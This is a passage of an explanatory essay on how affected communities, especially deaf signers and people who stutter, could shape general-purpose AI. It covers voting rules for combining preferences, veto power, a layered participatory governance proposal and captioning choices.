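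Developers could consult a modest number of well-chosen people about each important use, instead of asking a cross-section of humanity about values. This would require many more consultations, so developers would need to share results to avoid the fatigue that signers in Europe already report.

### Who decides when people disagree?

Signers disagree about AI, and the users of a general-purpose model disagree about far more. Someone has to turn their conflicting answers into a single way for the model to behave. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, shows that the result can depend heavily on how the answers are combined.

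Suppose a deaf patient asks a general assistant to interpret a medical appointment. The assistant could help her book a human interpreter and decline to translate ("book"), translate with a warning about errors ("translate"), or caption the doctor's speech and let her type replies ("caption"). Twenty-three people rank these invented options in a pattern that Conitzer and colleagues use to show how voting rules can disagree:

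| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Book | Translate | Caption |
| 4 | Book | Caption | Translate |
| 9 | Translate | Caption | Book |
| 4 | Caption | Book | Translate |
| 2 | Caption | Translate | Book |

Three well-known rules give three different winners:

- **Borda count.** Each first place earns two points and each second place one. "Caption" wins with 25 points, against 24 for "translate" and 20 for "book".
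- **Instant runoff.** "Caption" has the fewest first places and drops out. Its supporters' votes move to their second choices, and "book" beats "translate" by 12 to 11.
- **Ranked pairs.** "Book" beats "translate" by 12 to 11, "translate" beats "caption" by 13 to 10, and "caption" beats "book" by 15 to 8, so the majorities go round in a circle. The rule drops the narrowest result, which leaves "translate" in first place.

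In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless one person dictates the result. Conitzer and colleagues explain that the usual response is to drop one condition and let the choice between two options depend partly on how people rank the others.

Chatbot developers also use a voting rule, even if they think of it as statistics. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that the standard way of learning scores from people's comparisons ranks answers as a Borda count would. The match is exact only with unlimited data and a separate score for every answer. A Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate, so this training may make a chatbot bland.

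Adding a near-copy of one option can also change the winner. Suppose the developer adds a reworded version of "translate", which all 23 people rank just below the original. If the four places earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, "translate" now wins with 47 points, against 35 for "caption" and 32 for "book", although nobody has changed their mind. Language models often produce many versions of one answer, so this is a practical problem for developers. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but somebody still has to define how similar two answers must be to count as close.

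Comparisons also don't show how much people care. If 98 hearing people would each gain 0.1 from one answer and two deaf people would each gain 10 from another, the first answer would win by 98 to 2, even though its total benefit is 9.8 and the other's is 20. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can reveal enough about how preferences vary to account for such differences.

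Disagreement among stakeholders doesn't justify failing to consult them, because a developer who asks nobody still favors some people's values over others'. When people disagree, developers have good reason to ask how strongly they feel and to publish the rule for combining their answers.

Sometimes the developer doesn't have to choose one option for everyone. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group of diners who split up and go to different restaurants. An assistant could offer captions to one patient and help another book an interpreter. But a government that adopts one system for all its citizens can't easily do this, and people with different needs often share the same space. *Cripping AI* mentions video meetings in which blind participants may want visual privacy while their deaf colleagues want visual cues. Giving each person a separate assistant would not settle whether the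 cameras should be on.

### What if people would change their minds?

People may reject a product they would later like. Deaf people enthusiastically adopted text messaging, but a survey beforehand might have found little interest. People's predictions of what they will like are even less reliable for general models, because users keep finding new things to do with them.

However, a developer can overrule anyone by dismissing their objections as uninformed. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether the "true" values behind people's inconsistent answers correspond to anything real, and whether someone could abuse "corrections" to remove inconvenient feedback.

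De Meulder's own work shows how easily others can put a criticism to a new use. She criticised governments for treating interpreters as a quick fix for including deaf people. She now finds that researchers regularly cite that criticism as a reason to develop sign-language AI, as if a complaint about interpreting were evidence of demand for the technology.

Approval from people who have used a product can also mislead. *Cripping AI* quotes De Meulder's observation that many deaf people have coped with poor interpreting all their lives and may treat an avatar's signing as "another signing style they'll have to put up with". If complaints about an avatar stop after a year, the avatar may have improved, or viewers may have given up.

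Continued use is better evidence of approval when people have a good alternative. Deaf people's use of text messaging is reasonably good evidence, because they could have gone on using text telephones. A developer can reasonably take the chance that people will change their minds about a product, as long as they remain free to decline it. The harder it is to decline, the stronger the case for getting agreement first. An employer who requires staff to use an AI assistant can't treat their use of it as approval.

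### Should one group have a veto?

If every affected group could block a general-purpose model, developers would release very little. If 50 groups each had an independent 5% chance of objecting to a new feature, the chance that none objected would be 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

A rule that protects one group can harm another. *Cripping AI* describes how AI companies' safeguards can withhold information that blind users need, such as who somebody is or what hazards are in a private space. A sighted person can often get the same information by looking. But a stranger in the room may have good reasons not to want an AI system to identify her, so neither blind users nor bystanders should set the rule alone.

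A veto also applies to members of the group who want the product, such as the deaf European who hoped AI would free them from interpreters. De Meulder thinks Deaf organisations may face a "double bind", because they have to defend reliable access for everyone while their members have different needs and resources.

A narrower veto that binds institutions but not individuals would reduce both problems, as it would for interpreting apps. Fifty groups could each veto a different institutional use without taking the model away from everyone else.

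### A layer between the model and its uses

Suresh and colleagues propose a way to organise these narrower decisions. They reviewed how developers of general models involve outsiders, including through paid ratings, public constitutions and "red teaming", in which experts try to make a model misbehave. Participants mostly gave opinions that developers could use or ignore.

Suresh and colleagues conclude that there is a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how much any community can shape a model intended for nearly everyone. One reason is that companies have little incentive to share control. Another is that people know most about their own circumstances, while a general model needs rules that apply everywhere. The researchers argue that making a model's code and data public would not remove the ceiling, because some central body would still have to run the project.

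Their proposal adds two layers above the general model, or "foundation". A "subfloor" contains shared data, tests and rules for one field, such as health care. Non-profits, unions, local governments or advocacy groups would own most of it. The "surface" is a particular use, such as a tool in one clinic, and the people affected decide whether they want it.

Suresh and colleagues apply this to software that transcribes medical appointments. Patient organisations record speech in their communities' dialects and accents and identify dangers to check for, such as errors in the care of Black mothers. They pool the recordings to improve a shared model and test it regularly. A clinic and its patients can then use the results to decide whether they want transcription, without repeating all that work.

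For a deaf patient who signs to a general assistant, the layers might look like this:

| Layer | Who would take part | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | The assistant's developer | Maintain the model and fix faults that the other layers report |
| Subfloor | Deaf and deafblind associations, interpreters and patient groups | Collect recordings with consent, list dangerous errors, and test the assistant with signed medical questions |
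| Surface | One clinic's deaf patients and staff | Decide which tasks the assistant may handle, if any, and how patients reach an interpreter |

Suppose a patient signs, "Can I take ibuprofen with this?" The translation software misses her raised eyebrows, so the AI assistant receives "I can take ibuprofen with this" and may treat her question as a fact. Testing the assistant only in written English would miss this mistake, and testing only the translation wouldn't show how the assistant responds to it. Signers could test the whole sequence once and share the result with every clinic. A clinic might then use the assistant to change appointments but send questions about medicines to a pharmacist, with an interpreter.

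Parts of such a layer already exist for interpreting. MultiLingual's *CoSET SAFE AI Task Force Proposes a Risk Framework for Automated Interpreting* describes the toolkit from two advocacy groups as a set of checklists that help buyers and vendors judge an automated service. The task force's work covers more than sign language. In notes for Colorado officials, the Coalition for Sign Language Equity in Technology said the task force had wanted feedback from Deaf people and other language communities, including speakers of languages with few resources. But the checklists are only advice unless a law or contract requires buyers to use them.

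The proposal works less well when people use a general assistant directly. Parents who ask a chatbot about their deaf baby don't go through a clinic, so there is no surface layer where Deaf people could object to a bad answer. A Deaf association would have to persuade the developer to change the model.

Suresh and colleagues suggest that a subfloor could bargain with developers. In their example, a media union pools its members' copyright claims and demands payment when companies train models on their work. Deaf organisations could similarly bargain over recordings of signing, which are scarce. That would give them much less influence over what a chatbot tells parents in English, because the developer doesn't need the recordings for that.

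The three case studies are hypothetical, although Suresh and colleagues discussed each with an expert in the field. They acknowledge that responsibility could become unclear when an error passes through several layers, much as it can between an app store and the makers of its apps. Their plan would also take time from people who may have little to spare. The European Union of the Deaf, for example, has seven staff and could not test every new model in dozens of sign languages.

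### From signing to stuttering

*Cripping AI*, published in June 2026, tries to extend the lesson from sign-language technology to systems that most people use. It asks developers to question whose idea of "normal" is built into a system, treat disabled people's knowledge as expertise, and take account of the work disabled people do to make technology usable.

The paper's sign-language case shows what can happen when developers treat the wrong people's performance as the standard. It cites a survey of more than 10,000 deaf signers in China, fewer than 10% of whom could fully understand the interpreters on television. A system could match those interpreters perfectly and still be hard for most deaf viewers to follow.

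The paper then discusses speech recognition, which developers have mostly optimised for fluent speakers. Voice assistants may cut off people who stutter when their speech blocks, and automatic captions may invent words when a speaker repeats sounds. To fix these errors, developers need recordings of stuttering and people to label them.

In one widely cited collection of stuttered English speech, annotators who stutter disagreed with the existing labels for more than 25% of the clips. They used cues such as breathing and speaking speed, while annotators who don't stutter often followed rigid rules or relied on what they could hear. The disagreement shows that the existing labels were not settled, but it doesn't prove that the new ones were better. *Cripping AI* notes that even professionals label stuttering subjectively, and does not report how often annotators who stutter disagreed with one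 another.

People who stutter also questioned what the software was for. Captioning systems usually remove repetitions, on the assumption that everyone wants a clean transcript. Many people who stutter wanted the option of captions that kept every repetition, because they regarded stuttering as a normal way to speak and part of who they were. A developer who measured only how clean the transcript was would count the repetitions these users wanted as mistakes. Offering both kinds of caption would solve this without requiring them all to agree.

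Speech recognition only partly tests whether the lessons apply to general-purpose AI, because it serves a very broad public but has one main purpose. *Cripping AI* has less evidence about chatbots and leaves much of model training and governance to future work. Its four researchers also rely heavily on their own projects. One of them stutters, but none is deaf, blind or a signer, so the stuttering case is closer to their experience than the other two.

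### Which lessons carry over?

| Lesson from sign-language technology | Does it transfer? | What it means for a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Ask people about their aims before deciding what to build | Intact | A school, clinic or employer can ask before choosing a use, even though the model already exists |
| Let people reject every option on the list | Intact | "Don't use AI for this" must be a possible answer |
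| Let affected people help define errors | Intact | Labels and tests need their judgement, as the stuttering recordings show |
| Consult the community's own organisations | With changes | Choose different groups for each use, recruit extra people from small groups, and publish the rule for combining answers |
| Give affected people the power to stop a project | With changes | Apply the power to an institution's use of the model, not to the whole model |
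| Keep unreliable tools to low-stakes uses | With changes | Developers can't foresee every use, so institutions must set limits too |
| Use control of scarce data to bargain | With changes | It works only where the developer needs that community's data |
| Let one community decide what the whole system is for | No | A general model has no single community or purpose |
| Rely on people's freedom not to use a product | No | Other people's use of the model can still affect them |
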